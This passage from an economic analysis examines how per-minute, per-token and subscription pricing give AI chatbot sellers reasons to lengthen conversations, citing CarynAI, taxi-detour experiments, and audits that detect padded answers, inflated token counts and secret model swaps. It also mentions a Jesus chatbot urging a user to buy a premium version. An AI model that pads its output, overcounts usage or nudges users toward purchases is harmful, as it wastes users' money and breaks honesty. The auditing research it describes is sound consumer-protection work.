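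At $1 a minute, somebody who talks for two hours a day pays $3,600 in a 30-day month. Marjorie hoped for 20,000 regular users and $5 million a month, or $250 each, which buys about eight minutes a day. One user at Meyer's threshold would therefore have brought in as much as 14 of those customers. Such a company has a strong financial reason not to intervene with its heaviest users.

Demand rose quickly after the first press reports. Marjorie's business manager said that 8,000 people had paid for ten minutes or more within 48 hours (Sternlicht, 2023, *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users*). The service stopped accepting new customers, then let in 500 a day. The chatbot was also far more sexual than Marjorie and the developers said they had expected. Sexual conversation may well have kept people paying, but this doesn't show that anyone trained the chatbot for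 that purpose.

CarynAI lasted less than a year. The Conversation reports that the original service was interrupted when police arrested Forever Voices' chief executive for attempted arson. Marjorie then sold the rights to BanterAI, a startup that offered AI phone calls with influencers and tried to make the character friendly instead of romantic. Users remained sexually aggressive, the chatbot went along with it, and Marjorie closed it in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of her persona. Conversation length was not a reported reason for her decision. She was earning around $1 million a year from Snapchat under the same name and face, so she had more to lose from a disturbing chatbot than a company that could switch to another influencer.

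### What a visible meter does to the user

People who pay by the minute have a reason to end a conversation that subscribers lack. If that reason is strong enough, conversations with a metered chatbot could be shorter than those with a flat-fee one, even if the seller would prefer longer ones. A good deal of evidence supports this serious objection to the idea that per-minute pricing leads to long conversations.

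In 1996, a price change at the internet provider America Online (AOL) came close to testing how charging for time affects use. AOL's customers had been paying $9.95 a month for five hours online, and the company moved them to unlimited use for $19.95 unless they objected (CNNfn, *AOL pricing draws fire*, 1996). According to Odlyzko's *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, the average customer spent 14 minutes a day online in the last quarter before the change, 31 minutes two quarters later and 40 minutes after a year. The web was improving during this time, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. But home users in France, who still paid for the phone call that connected them, stayed between 14 and 17 minutes a day from late 1997 to early 2000.

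Even a very low price can greatly reduce how much people use a service. In the INDEX experiment, which Odlyzko reanalysed, 56 people had a week of free internet access at home and then six weeks in which they paid for each megabyte. They downloaded 193 megabytes on average in the free week, 143 in weeks when the price was below one cent, and 64 when it was between one and two cents. At two cents, downloading 193 megabytes would have cost about $4. Odlyzko concludes that people dislike metering itself, not just the expense. But participants may have downloaded more than usual in the free week because they knew it would end.

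Economists call the dislike of watching a charge rise the taximeter effect. A taxi ride is less enjoyable when the passenger can see the fare going up, even if the total is the same. In *Managing Your Customer's Tariff Choice*, Lambrecht and Skiera found that this effect is one reason people buy flat rates that cost them more than paying for what they use. They had up to five months of billing records for 10,882 customers of a European internet provider, and survey answers from 941 customers. More than half of those who had chosen too large a plan were paying at least twice what the cheapest one would have cost them. Some had overestimated how much they would use, some wanted protection against an unexpectedly large bill, and others enjoyed the service more when it was already paid for.

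Not everyone prefers a flat rate. In an earlier survey cited by Lambrecht and Skiera, which covered services such as health clubs, cruise food and long-distance calls, 52 percent of people on average preferred a flat rate and 28 percent preferred to pay per use. But the preference for a flat rate can be very persistent. In trials by the American phone company Bell in the 1970s, most customers who made almost no calls still kept the unlimited plan. One AOL member complained to the company's chairman, Steve Case, that she felt cheated by hourly charges. Case looked up her account and told her the flat rate would cost her more, and she replied that she didn't care.

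Science Says' *Show the cost of each AI prompt* summarises a 2026 study by Wang and Lee of 1.8 million requests to an image-generating service. When the service showed people their consumption, they spent 5 percent more time writing their requests and 8 percent less time generating variants of the same picture. These effects are modest, and someone ordering pictures is in a different frame of mind from someone confiding in an AI companion.

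A per-minute price also has to be predictable if it is to make people stop sooner. Shih, Katz and Joseph (2001), in *Pricing experiments for a computer-telephony-service usage allocation*, gave students in a Berkeley dormitory a weekly allowance of tokens to spend on phone calls. When the price went up at a set point in the call, 18 percent of calls ended after the increase, compared with 6 percent otherwise. When the price depended on how many other people were calling, the students didn't hang up any earlier, probably because they couldn't tell how long the higher price would last. A chatbot whose price rose after half an hour might therefore persuade some people to stop, but it would also give the seller more reason to keep the others talking.

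*The Impact of Tariff Structure on Customer Retention, Usage, and Profitability* (Iyengar, Jedidi and colleagues, 2011) analyses 13 months of data from a randomised trial of a new phone service in 214 households. Of the households that paid only by the minute, 25 percent dropped out, compared with 43 percent of those that also paid a monthly fee. After adjusting for the different prices, the paper estimates that the monthly fee reduced use by 38.7 percent over the year. Both groups paid by the minute, so these results don't contradict the AOL figures. They do suggest that customers who pay only by the minute can be loyal, even though the price per minute rose from 10 to 60 cents during the trial.

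People probably talk less to a chatbot that charges by the minute than they would to the same chatbot for a flat fee. But per-minute pricing limits their spending without ensuring that they get value for it. Someone who decides to spend $20 at $2 a minute will hang up after ten minutes whether or not the chatbot has padded its answers. If a third of the call was padding, they got less than seven minutes of help. Per-minute pricing also restrains only people who keep track of what they are spending, and CarynAI's heaviest users carried on at $60 an hour.

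Sellers, too, have reason to dislike a visible meter, because it drives customers away. In Lambrecht and Skiera's data, customers whose plan was too small, and who therefore kept paying for extra use, left the provider at several times the rate of those on the right plan. Those whose plan was too large were not significantly more likely to leave. A company that charges by the minute can therefore expect to do better by hiding the meter or selling minutes in advance.

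### Bundles, coins and credits

Just Like Me, a California company, sells video calls with an AI-generated Jesus for $1.99 a minute, or $49.99 a month for 45 minutes. *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus*, a 2026 Associated Press story in the Durango Herald, describes an avatar that offers prayer and encouragement, remembers earlier conversations and pauses before it answers. Users who are charged by the minute pay for those pauses, at about ten cents for every three seconds.

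| Minutes used in the month | Cost by the minute | Cost with the bundle | Bundle price per minute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $19.90 | $49.99 | $5.00 |
| 25 | $49.75 | $49.99 | $2.00 |
| 45 | $89.55 | $49.99 | $1.11 |

The bundle is cheaper for anyone who talks for more than about 25 minutes a month. It also reverses the company's incentive to prolong calls. If a minute costs the company ten cents to supply, as in the earlier example, the company makes $1.89 on each extra minute from a customer who pays by the minute, but loses ten cents on each extra minute from a customer who has already paid for a bundle. A customer who uses only ten of the 45 minutes saves the company $3.50 compared with one who uses them all.

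The reversal is much weaker than the original incentive, and it may not hold all month. Suppose a customer who runs out pays the ordinary $1.99 for each further minute. A minute of padding in the first week then costs the company ten cents, but it uses up a minute that the customer may want in the last week and will have to buy. Padding is profitable if the chance of the customer running out and buying that minute is above about 5 percent, since 5 percent of $1.99 is about ten cents. The company would make the most money by keeping calls short for customers who never come near the limit and long for everyone else.

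Research on phone plans suggests that many customers use more than their included minutes. *When Talk is “Free”* (Ascarza, Lambrecht and Vilcassim, 2012) followed 5,831 customers of a South Asian mobile company that introduced plans with included minutes. Those who switched to the new plans talked 15.1 percent more than before, while those who stayed on the old ones talked 0.9 percent more. Customers exceeded their allowance in 72 percent of the monthly records for the new plans, by 88 percent on average. Some may have switched because they expected to talk more. But the change in prices explained only part of the increase, and the researchers think that free minutes made people value the whole service more, including the minutes they had to pay for.

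Customers who become attached to an AI character are more likely to run out of minutes. Just Like Me's chief executive, Chris Breed, told the Associated Press that users feel "a little accountable to the AI" and regard it as a friend. The character can also promote purchases itself. Graham Martin, a podcast host who tried a different app named Text With Jesus, was alarmed when its Jesus began encouraging him to buy the premium version. A character on a per-minute service could make a similar suggestion when a customer's bundle is about to run out.

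Other apps sell coins or message credits, which also charge for use but in a different unit. If 100 coins cost $10 and a minute of conversation costs five coins, the price is 50 cents a minute. The taximeter effect should be weaker here, because users have to work out that price themselves and have already spent the money by the time they use the coins. A chatbot that charges by the minute earns more by speaking slowly, while one that charges by the message earns more by giving half an answer and asking whether the user wants the rest.

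A seller's incentives depend more on how it treats unspent credits than on what it calls them. Gupta distinguishes credits that customers buy in advance from credits that come with a subscription as an allowance. When customers buy credits in advance, a longer conversation makes them buy more sooner, so the seller gains from length almost as if it were charging by the minute. When an allowance expires each month, the seller gains from unused credits. The terms vary even between similar-looking products. HeyGen, which makes AI videos, lets customers carry credits over, while the image generator Midjourney does not let them carry over its "fast" processing time. Some sellers also top up the balance automatically when it runs low, so users no longer have to decide whether to go on.

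### Evidence from taxis and garages

Even if sellers have an incentive to pad a service, we don't know how many will do it. Taxi rides are useful for studying this because researchers can use GPS to measure how much of a journey was unnecessary, whereas nobody can say exactly how long a conversation about a marriage should have been.

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with undercover taxi passengers in Athens. According to *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), five experimenters took 348 rides on 16 routes, in groups of three who travelled between the same places at nearly the same time. One passenger only named the destination, in Greek. Another added that he didn't know the city, so the driver could infer that he probably wouldn't notice a detour. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the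 Greek fare rules either.

Drivers took the two strangers on detours about twice as long as the local passenger's. They overcharged about 20 percent of the English speakers, through bogus surcharges and similar tricks, but only about 5 percent of the others. Looking rich made little difference. Most drivers didn't cheat, but those who did seem to have cheated in whatever way the passenger could not check.

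The detours were also fairly short. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, covers the first 174 rides. These averaged 12.9 kilometres, including one unnecessary kilometre, or 8 percent. In a ten-minute call, 8 percent would be 48 seconds, which few users would notice.

Drivers in Athens also lost little by taking longer routes than necessary. The city had about 350 taxis for every 100,000 people, more than three times the American average, and drivers often waited a long time between fares. The fixed part of the fare therefore did little to deter detours, and a fixed charge per conversation would likewise do little to keep a chatbot from prolonging conversations.

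A second experiment is relevant to services that someone other than the user pays for. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013), passengers took 256 taxi rides, each time saying they were not from Athens and asking for a receipt. On half the rides, they added that their employer would reimburse them. Drivers overcharged on 35.2 percent of those rides and 22.7 percent of the others, and the difference came almost entirely from male passengers. Detours were no longer on the reimbursed rides than on the others. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that a passenger on expenses doesn't mind a higher fare but does mind arriving late. If so, a user whose employer pays for a chatbot may still object to padding because it takes up the user's own time, but not if the user enjoys the conversation.

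Similar evidence is harder to get for professionals who charge by the hour. Garages usually charge for labour this way, and Balafoutas and colleagues note that garages can inflate the hours. They cite a US Department of Transportation estimate that more than half of spending on car repairs was unnecessary. They also describe an undercover study by Schneider, who found that unnecessary repairs were common and that garages served customers no better when they had a reputation to protect. But Schneider could not rule out incompetence as the cause, and a cautious mechanic may replace a part early in good faith. The same doubt would arise with a chatbot, since a long answer may be padded, badly written or sensibly thorough.

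Employment can also weaken the incentive. A mechanic on a fixed wage earns nothing extra from a longer repair, even if the garage does, and may not bother to do unnecessary work. The taxi drivers in Athens owned their cars or leased them for a fixed sum, so they kept whatever they made from a detour. With a chatbot, there is no employee whose fixed wage could weaken the owner's incentive to prolong a conversation.

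### Business voice agents

A business that uses a voice agent to answer its phones pays the voice supplier for each minute its customers spend talking to the agent. At OpenAI's list price of five cents a minute, an insurer that takes 10,000 five-minute calls a month pays $2,500 for the voice alone. If every call ran 30 seconds longer, the insurer would pay OpenAI another $250 a month and gain nothing unless the extra time helped the callers.

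OpenAI also bills for silence. If the caller spends 40 seconds looking for a policy number and the insurer's computer takes 20 seconds to find the record, that silent minute is a fifth of the call and costs the insurer $500 a month. OpenAI earns money from both delays, though it causes neither. The insurer can reduce them by asking callers to have the number ready or by speeding up its own database. For a search that takes several minutes, it could end the session and ring the caller back.

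As in the Yelp case, the business that pays for the extra minutes also writes the agent's instructions, so the supplier has far less power to prolong calls than CarynAI's makers had. The supplier mostly influences call length through how quickly the voice responds and how wordy it is by default.

A business that uses a voice agent to sell something is an exception, because it may want long calls if people who stay on the line are more likely to buy. The supplier and the business then both gain from prolonging the call, and only the person who answered the phone loses.

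### Rushed callers

A business that pays by the minute can also make its calls too short. Call centres had this problem long before AI. Many of them judge their staff by average handling time, which is the average time spent on a call, including holds and any paperwork afterward. Workers under pressure to keep that average low can do so by giving hasty answers, transferring callers or ending calls before the problem is solved. Miss Cleo's psychic readers had the opposite incentive, because they could lose work if their average fell too low.

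Suppose 100 customers each have a problem that takes eight minutes to solve properly. Solving them all on the first call would take 800 minutes. If the agent instead hurries everyone off the phone after five minutes, and 70 customers call back for another five minutes each, the total is 850 minutes. Average handling time per call falls by more than a third, which looks like an improvement, but the business pays more, its supplier earns more, and most of the customers have to call twice.

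Rushing saves the business money if fewer than 60 of the 100 customers call back. Some of the others will have got what they needed in five minutes and some will have given up, but the average handling time doesn't show how many did each. A business whose customers cannot easily leave may have little incentive to find out. Charging for each resolved problem would remove the incentive to count minutes, but someone would have to decide what counts as resolved.

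Voice agents should make it cheaper to spend extra time with callers. A human agent who costs $20 an hour costs 33 cents a minute, so three extra minutes with a confused caller cost a dollar. With a voice agent, at a total of about six cents a minute, they cost 18 cents. A transfer to a human who would spend ten minutes on the problem costs about $3.33, so the extra three minutes break even if they prevent a transfer about one time in 18. A business that keeps its old handling-time target for a voice agent will therefore rush its callers to save very little. It may also rush them more consistently, since a human agent can ignore the target when a caller is in tears, but a voice agent will do so only if the business has allowed it.

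## Charging by the token

Developers that sell access to their language models usually charge for text, measured in tokens, instead of time. Customers can't easily count the tokens themselves, and they may be paying for text they never see.

### How the bill adds up

OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens. Input is everything the model processes, including the deployer's instructions and the conversation so far. Cached input is text the model has processed recently, which is charged at a lower rate. Output is the text the model generates.

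In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the Claude model in its title, down from $10 and $50 for that model's predecessor.

Output can include text that the customer never sees. Many models write working notes, called reasoning or thinking tokens, before they answer. Google labels the output price of its Gemini models "including thinking tokens", so a thinking token costs the customer as much as a token of the answer.

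Suppose a user sends GPT-6.2 Astra ten messages of 100 tokens each, and the model responds to each with 600 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 400-token answer. With each new message, the software resends the earlier messages and answers but, we assume, not the reasoning. On the first turn, the model reads 100 tokens and writes 1,000, which costs 4.1 cents. On the tenth, it reads 4,600 tokens and again writes 1,000, which costs 7.7 cents, although the question and answer are the same length as on the first turn.

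Over N turns, the model reads 100N + 500 × N(N − 1)/2 tokens. The second term, the resent history, grows roughly with the square of N. Oz's warning in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the whole bill grows this way overstates the problem for an ordinary chat, because output grows only in proportion to the number of turns and caching makes most of the history cheap. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to read it back.

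| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 4.1 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Tenth turn | 7.7 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Ten turns in all | 58.8 cents | 45.4 cents |
| Twenty turns in all | $1.58 | $0.93 |

The right-hand column applies when the software caches everything it can and the user never pauses for more than half an hour. Under those conditions, a conversation twice as long costs about twice as much, compared with 2.7 times as much without caching.

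Hidden reasoning accounts for 24 of the 45.4 cents. If the model reasoned for twice as long and gave the same answers, the bill would rise to 69 cents and the conversation would look the same to the user. Customers have some control over the amount of reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, they can set that model's reasoning effort to one of five levels, from low to max. But a level doesn't specify a number of tokens, and more reasoning often improves an answer, so customers can't tell how much reasoning a question needed.

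Very long conversations can also cost more per token, because GPT-6 Astra's input price doubles for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. At list price, a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. The user in the example would need more than 500 exchanges to pass that length, but software that reads long documents could do so in a few.

### What a seller can gain

A seller who charges by the token can gain at the customer's expense by reporting more tokens than the model produced, by making the model write more than the customer needs, or by running a cheaper model than the one it advertised. A customer pays four cents in output charges for a 1,000-token answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose computing costs the seller half the price. Reporting 1,200 tokens earns the seller an extra 0.8 cents, all of it profit. Making the model write the extra 200 tokens brings in the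 same 0.8 cents but costs the seller 0.4 cents. Secretly using GPT-6.2 Sol, whose list price is a quarter of Astra's, saves the seller 1.5 cents.

Misreporting and substitution are both overcharging, while padding is overtreatment, so an accurate count is no protection against it.

### Misreporting the count

A provider can misreport token counts because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a user asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can claim that the model wrote the same word in four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

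In the paper's model, the user is the principal and the provider is the agent. If the model generates n tokens and the provider reports m, the provider's profit is

pm − cn − k,

where p is the price per token, c is the cost of generating one, and k is the cost of working out what to report. The model has already generated its n tokens by the time the provider reports anything, so each token added to m is worth the full price. The user cares only about the text, which doesn't change.

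Competition can make this worse. A dishonest newcomer could advertise a price 20 percent below an honest rival's, report 25 percent more tokens than the model wrote, and earn as much from each answer while attracting more customers.

One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Many services let the model choose only from a group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95 percent. A reported token outside that group could not have come from the model, so the user would have grounds to dispute it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division of a text into tokens that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

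But a dishonest provider can profit from any division longer than the true one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some of the tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, the program overcharged by up to 11.2 percent at a threshold of 99 percent, 1.8 percent at 95 and 0.28 percent at 90. In most cases the extra revenue more than covered the cost of the check.

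These results come from settings that made the model's choices unusually random, which suits creative writing but also makes odd ways of splitting text into tokens more plausible. With a strict threshold, a provider could overcharge only a little. But a provider that discloses nothing doesn't face this limit and could bill every letter as a token.

The paper proposes charging by the character. It proves that, among pricing schemes that add up a separate price for each token, only those linear in the characters remove the incentive to misreport. If two divisions of the same text had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. "Damascus", for example, must cost the same however the provider divides it. Since any token can be split into single characters, its price must equal the sum of their prices.

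A provider can convert a per-token price to a per-character price by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The provider's average profit stays about the same, but the profit on individual answers varies because the cost of computing still depends on tokens. In the experiments, a provider of Llama-3.2-1B with an average margin of 20 percent would have made money on 92.4 percent of answers. The losses came mainly from answers with few characters per token, including many in languages other than English. A provider might respond by charging more for those languages or serving them badly.

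Charging by the character doesn't prevent padding, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. "Damascus." has nine characters, while "The oldest city in the world is Damascus." has 41, so a provider that can't invent tokens can still sell more than four times as much text by having the model answer in a full sentence.

An alternative is to keep charging by the token and check the provider's count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit in which a trusted outsider sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor compares the reported count with the average number of tokens the model would use to write the same text. A running score starts at 1, rises when the reported count is above that average and falls when it is below. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider. An honest provider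 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being flagged, while the dishonest providers in the experiments were flagged within about 70 answers.

The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities. These are easy to get for models that anyone can download, but the developer of a private model would have to cooperate or be forced to by law. Both the audit and charging by the character work only on text that the auditor can see, so neither would catch a provider that overstated the amount of hidden reasoning.

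### Writing more than the customer needs

Security researchers had already studied how outsiders could sabotage a provider by making its model produce needlessly long answers, which wastes computing. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where the provider lengthens the answers. A provider that charges by the token profits from longer answers and is much better placed than an outsider to cause them.

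Chen and colleagues tested five methods of lengthening a model's answers. The methods intervene at different points between the customer's question and the answer, and range from hidden instructions to additional training. Across four freely downloadable models and 500 multiple-choice questions, every method made the average answer more than 10.2 times its normal length on every model, and the largest increase was to 720.2 times. Accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. On the same questions, misreporting the token count of an unchanged answer raised the count to only 1.3 to 1.5 times the true number.

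The multiples are so large partly because the normal answers were so short. The researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so if the average was 720 times the normal answer, the normal answer was under six tokens, perhaps just the chosen option. Ten times that is a couple of sentences, which many customers would prefer to a single letter. An answer about a lease or a rash already runs to hundreds of tokens, and there's no reason to expect it to grow tenfold without the customer noticing.

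Some losses of accuracy were also much larger than the average. One method lowered a model's score from 83.0 to 67.6 percent, and another lowered a different model's from 72.2 to 60.6. The longest answers often looked strange as well. Another AI model judged a sample and rated 98.5 percent of normal answers as natural, compared with 97 percent for two of the five methods and only 25 percent for the method that produced the longest answers. A provider that wanted to keep its customers would have to limit itself to moderate padding.

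Customers can't detect moderate padding from length alone, because they don't know how long the answer would otherwise have been. The study's audit relies on a pattern called saturation, in which a model already pushed to write at length responds only weakly to a further push. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a request for a longer answer. An honest service should give a much longer answer the second time. A question scores one point if the second answer is longer by no more than about 60 percent, and two points if it is no longer at all. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores, and flags the service if they total three or more out of a possible six.

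In tests, the audit had an 85.1 percent chance of flagging a provider that pads its answers, averaged over providers that pad anywhere from a few answers to all of them. Two existing methods scored 71.7 and 66.7 percent. A provider that pads rarely is more likely to escape detection. With 50 questions instead of 20, the audit's average rose to 94.4 percent. False alarms averaged below 2 percent, although one model triggered them 7.3 percent of the time when its only instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

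The researchers then audited 15 live services that resell access to OpenAI models, without naming them, and flagged seven. Chen and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate below 2 percent on other models. If that rate holds here, 15 honest services would usually produce no flags, so chance is unlikely to explain seven. All seven flagged services were among the ten selling GPT-5 series models, while none of the four selling the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. Six of the seven scored exactly three, the lowest score that leads to a flag.

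The newer models may respond less to a request for a longer answer. If the reported counts included hidden reasoning, the request might also have changed the total very little. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would have helped distinguish these explanations from padding by the resellers, but the 15 results don't include that test.

A flag therefore shows that a service reacted to the request as a padded service would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove anyone padded the answers. Proof of padding wouldn't establish bad intent either, because the study counts any undisclosed intervention that lengthens the output, even one that the provider believes improves the answers. A reseller that tells the model to explain its reasoning to beginners would fit the definition, though some of its customers would welcome the explanations.

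### Cheaper models and payment for quality

A fixed price per token also rewards a seller for secretly using a cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, give the example of a healthcare provider that pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes. The seller could send some notes to a weaker model, and the customer would probably put any poor summaries down to chance. This seems to happen in practice. Chen and colleagues cite audits that found undisclosed substitutions by commercial resellers, as well as bills off by up to 62.8 percent.

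As a remedy, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen propose paying for the quality of the text instead of its length. Suppose a good model costs the seller three cents more per task than a cheap one, and produces acceptable work 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the cheap one. If the customer pays only for acceptable work, using the good model raises the seller's chance of payment by 30 percentage points. The fee must then be at least ten cents to make the good model worthwhile, since 30 percent of ten cents is three cents. If the cheap model succeeded 80 percent of the time, the fee would have to be at least 30 cents.

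The fee therefore depends on how much the models differ in performance rather than on how hard the task is. In calculations of such contracts for two sets of programming problems, the easier set required higher payments because the weaker models did nearly as well on it as the strongest. A customer may then reasonably decide the cheap model is good enough. Customers who don't know the seller's exact costs also have to pay more, about 15 percent more in these calculations.

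For conversation, where quality is a matter of degree, the study used scores from 1 to 10 that an AI judge had given to answers from three models. If the customer wants to keep the largest possible payment low, the best contract has them pay nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most and a bonus for the best. The payment doesn't depend on length or hidden reasoning, so the seller bears the cost of both. But if the judge gives long answers higher scores, the seller again has a reason to pad them.

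Judging every answer is also expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the customer starts with a cheap check and pays for a thorough one only when it is worth the money. In one calculation, a seller chooses between three OpenAI models, and the cheap check is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for any long answer without reading it, sends short answers to human judges, and pays $0.47 for those the judges prefer to a reference model's answer. The customer does 14 percent better than under the best contract without the optional second check.

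This contract reverses the usual incentive to write long answers, since a short answer can earn more than 15 times as much as a long one. It rewards short answers because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, the most expensive, so a short answer suggested that the seller had used the better model. Under a price per token, the same tendency gives sellers more reason to substitute the cheaper model, which costs less to run and may also produce more tokens to bill.

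Both papers calculate their contracts from benchmark data, but a real seller could do more than choose a model. For instance, it could tell the cheap model to be brief, which would make length a less reliable sign of which model wrote the answer. The contract would also suit quick factual questions much better than advice, because 250 characters is only about 40 words.

### Who gains from longer text

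Under token pricing, the developer earns more when the model writes more, and so does a reseller that adds a margin to each token. The deployer's gain depends on how it charges its own customers. At 45.4 cents for a ten-turn conversation, a deployer that charges users a flat $10 a month loses money on anyone who has more than 22 of these conversations a month. If it charges users for tokens at a 20 percent markup, it earns about 9 cents from the ten-turn conversation and 19 cents from the twenty-turn one.

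Resellers probably deserve the most suspicion. They can add hidden instructions or swap models without the developer's help, and Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that the market increasingly includes small providers with little reputation to lose. A customer who buys directly from the developer avoids the reseller's incentive but still faces the developer's.

Developers also have reasons to keep answers short. OpenAI cut its output price by 20 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but a customer saves nothing on output if the newer model writes 25 percent more to do the same job. Customers who compare the cost of a finished task will notice this, and developers compete for them. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as trained to complete tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", at a lower cost per task. Using fewer tokens also reduces the computing OpenAI needs to serve subscribers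 who pay a flat fee. A developer that wanted to profit from padding would have to limit it to customers who pay by the token.

Padding is also less profitable when computing is scarce. If a developer can already sell every token its machines produce, a padded answer only replaces tokens it could have sold to another customer at the same price. OpenAI offers discounts of 30 percent on some requests that can wait up to two hours and 40 percent on those that can wait up to eight, which suggests that its machines are busier at some times than others. Extra text adds most to the developer's profit when the machines would otherwise be idle.

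## Subscriptions and advertising

Most people who use a chatbot at home use a free version, sometimes with ads, or pay a flat monthly fee rather than paying by the minute or token. Each extra minute costs a flat-fee seller money, but the seller may still want longer conversations because someone who talks to a chatbot every evening is less likely to cancel.

### What a flat fee rewards

Let F be the monthly fee, c the cost of a minute and m the number of minutes a subscriber uses in a month. The seller makes F − cm from that subscriber each month. If the subscriber renews with probability r every month, the subscription lasts 1/(1 − r) months on average, and the seller can expect to make

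L = (F − cm)/(1 − r)

from it altogether. Now suppose the seller changes the chatbot so that the subscriber talks for x more minutes a month, and the chance of renewal rises by d. The change is profitable if

d × L > c × x,

which means that the extra loyalty must be worth more than the extra computing.

In the table, every subscriber pays $10 a month and has a 90 percent chance of renewing each month, so a subscription lasts ten months on average. Voice costs ten cents a minute, as in the earlier example, and typed conversation costs 0.2 cents a minute.

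| Monthly use | Profit per month | Profit over ten months | Rise in renewal rate that pays for ten more minutes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes of voice | $9.00 | $90 | 1.1 points |
| 40 minutes of voice | $6.00 | $60 | 1.7 points |
| 90 minutes of voice | $1.00 | $10 | 10 points |
| 600 minutes of typing | $8.80 | $88 | 0.02 points |

The seller has good reason to encourage more use by a subscriber who talks for only ten minutes a month, because that person may soon doubt that the subscription is worth $10. For a subscriber who talks for 90 minutes, another ten would pay off only if they made that person certain never to cancel. The seller loses money on anyone who talks for more than 100 minutes. With typed conversation, almost any gain in loyalty covers the cost of extra use, even for someone who already chats for 20 minutes a day.

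A seller can easily overestimate d, the effect of longer conversations on renewals. People who like a chatbot talk to it more and renew more often, so the heaviest users may renew most often even if lengthening their conversations would have no effect on whether they renew. To measure that effect, the seller would have to lengthen conversations for a random group of subscribers and see whether they renewed at a higher rate than the others.

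### Limits, weaker models and upgrades

A usage limit, set here at 100 minutes, stops the heaviest subscribers from costing more than they pay. A seller can also ration use by making people wait. Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI characters created by other users, has done this with its free version. Contrary Research, which studies startups for investors, describes free users waiting one or two minutes at busy times. According to Sacra, another investment-research firm, paying customers got priority at those times, along with faster replies and voice calls. A queue saves money by reducing demand at the busiest hour, which determines how many computers a company has to rent.

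Another method is to move heavy users to a cheaper model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI let free users of ChatGPT send ten messages to GPT-5 every five hours and then switched them to a smaller version. If a voice subscriber talks for 200 minutes a month, costing the seller $20, switching to a model that costs a quarter as much after the first hour would reduce the seller's cost to $9.50, just under the fee. A seller that announces the switch isn't cheating anyone, unlike a reseller that secretly swaps models, but the user still gets worse answers late in the month.

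Limits also help the seller sell bigger plans. Someone who uses 80 of 100 minutes doesn't need a bigger plan, but someone who runs out might buy one. Twenty more minutes would cost the seller $2. If an upgrade adds $8 a month to the seller's profit for ten months, the seller breaks even when those minutes raise the chance of an upgrade by 2.5 percentage points. So a limit that protects the seller from its heaviest users also gives it a reason to push moderate users towards the limit, much as the AI Jesus bundle did.

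### The gym comparison

A flat-fee business profits most from customers who pay every month and never turn up, and gyms have many of them. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Those who quit cancelled an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people are overconfident about how often they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel if they stop.

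A chatbot company can also profit from subscribers who forget to cancel, but perhaps not by much. If a subscriber who has lost interest keeps paying for 2.3 months, the company collects $23 at no cost. The subscriber in the table who talks for 40 minutes a month is worth $60. A forgotten subscription is worth more than that only if it lasts a good deal longer than a forgotten gym membership, which it might, since people are less likely to notice $10 on a bank statement than $70. Making it awkward to cancel would also make subscriptions last longer.

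An earlier paper by DellaVigna and Malmendier, *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004), works out the most profitable contracts for customers who overestimate their self-control. For things that are unpleasant now and beneficial later, such as exercise, the seller should charge a high flat fee and less than cost for each use. For things that are pleasant now and harmful later, it should charge more than cost for each use, because customers underestimate how much they will use.

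A language tutor resembles a gym. A companion chatbot is closer to a temptation, at least for users who later regret the time they spend on it, so the theory predicts that companies will sell companionship by the minute, the coin or the message. CarynAI and the coin apps fit this prediction. Character.AI, which offered unlimited chat for $9.99 a month, did not fit it for most of its history.

### Character.AI's accounts

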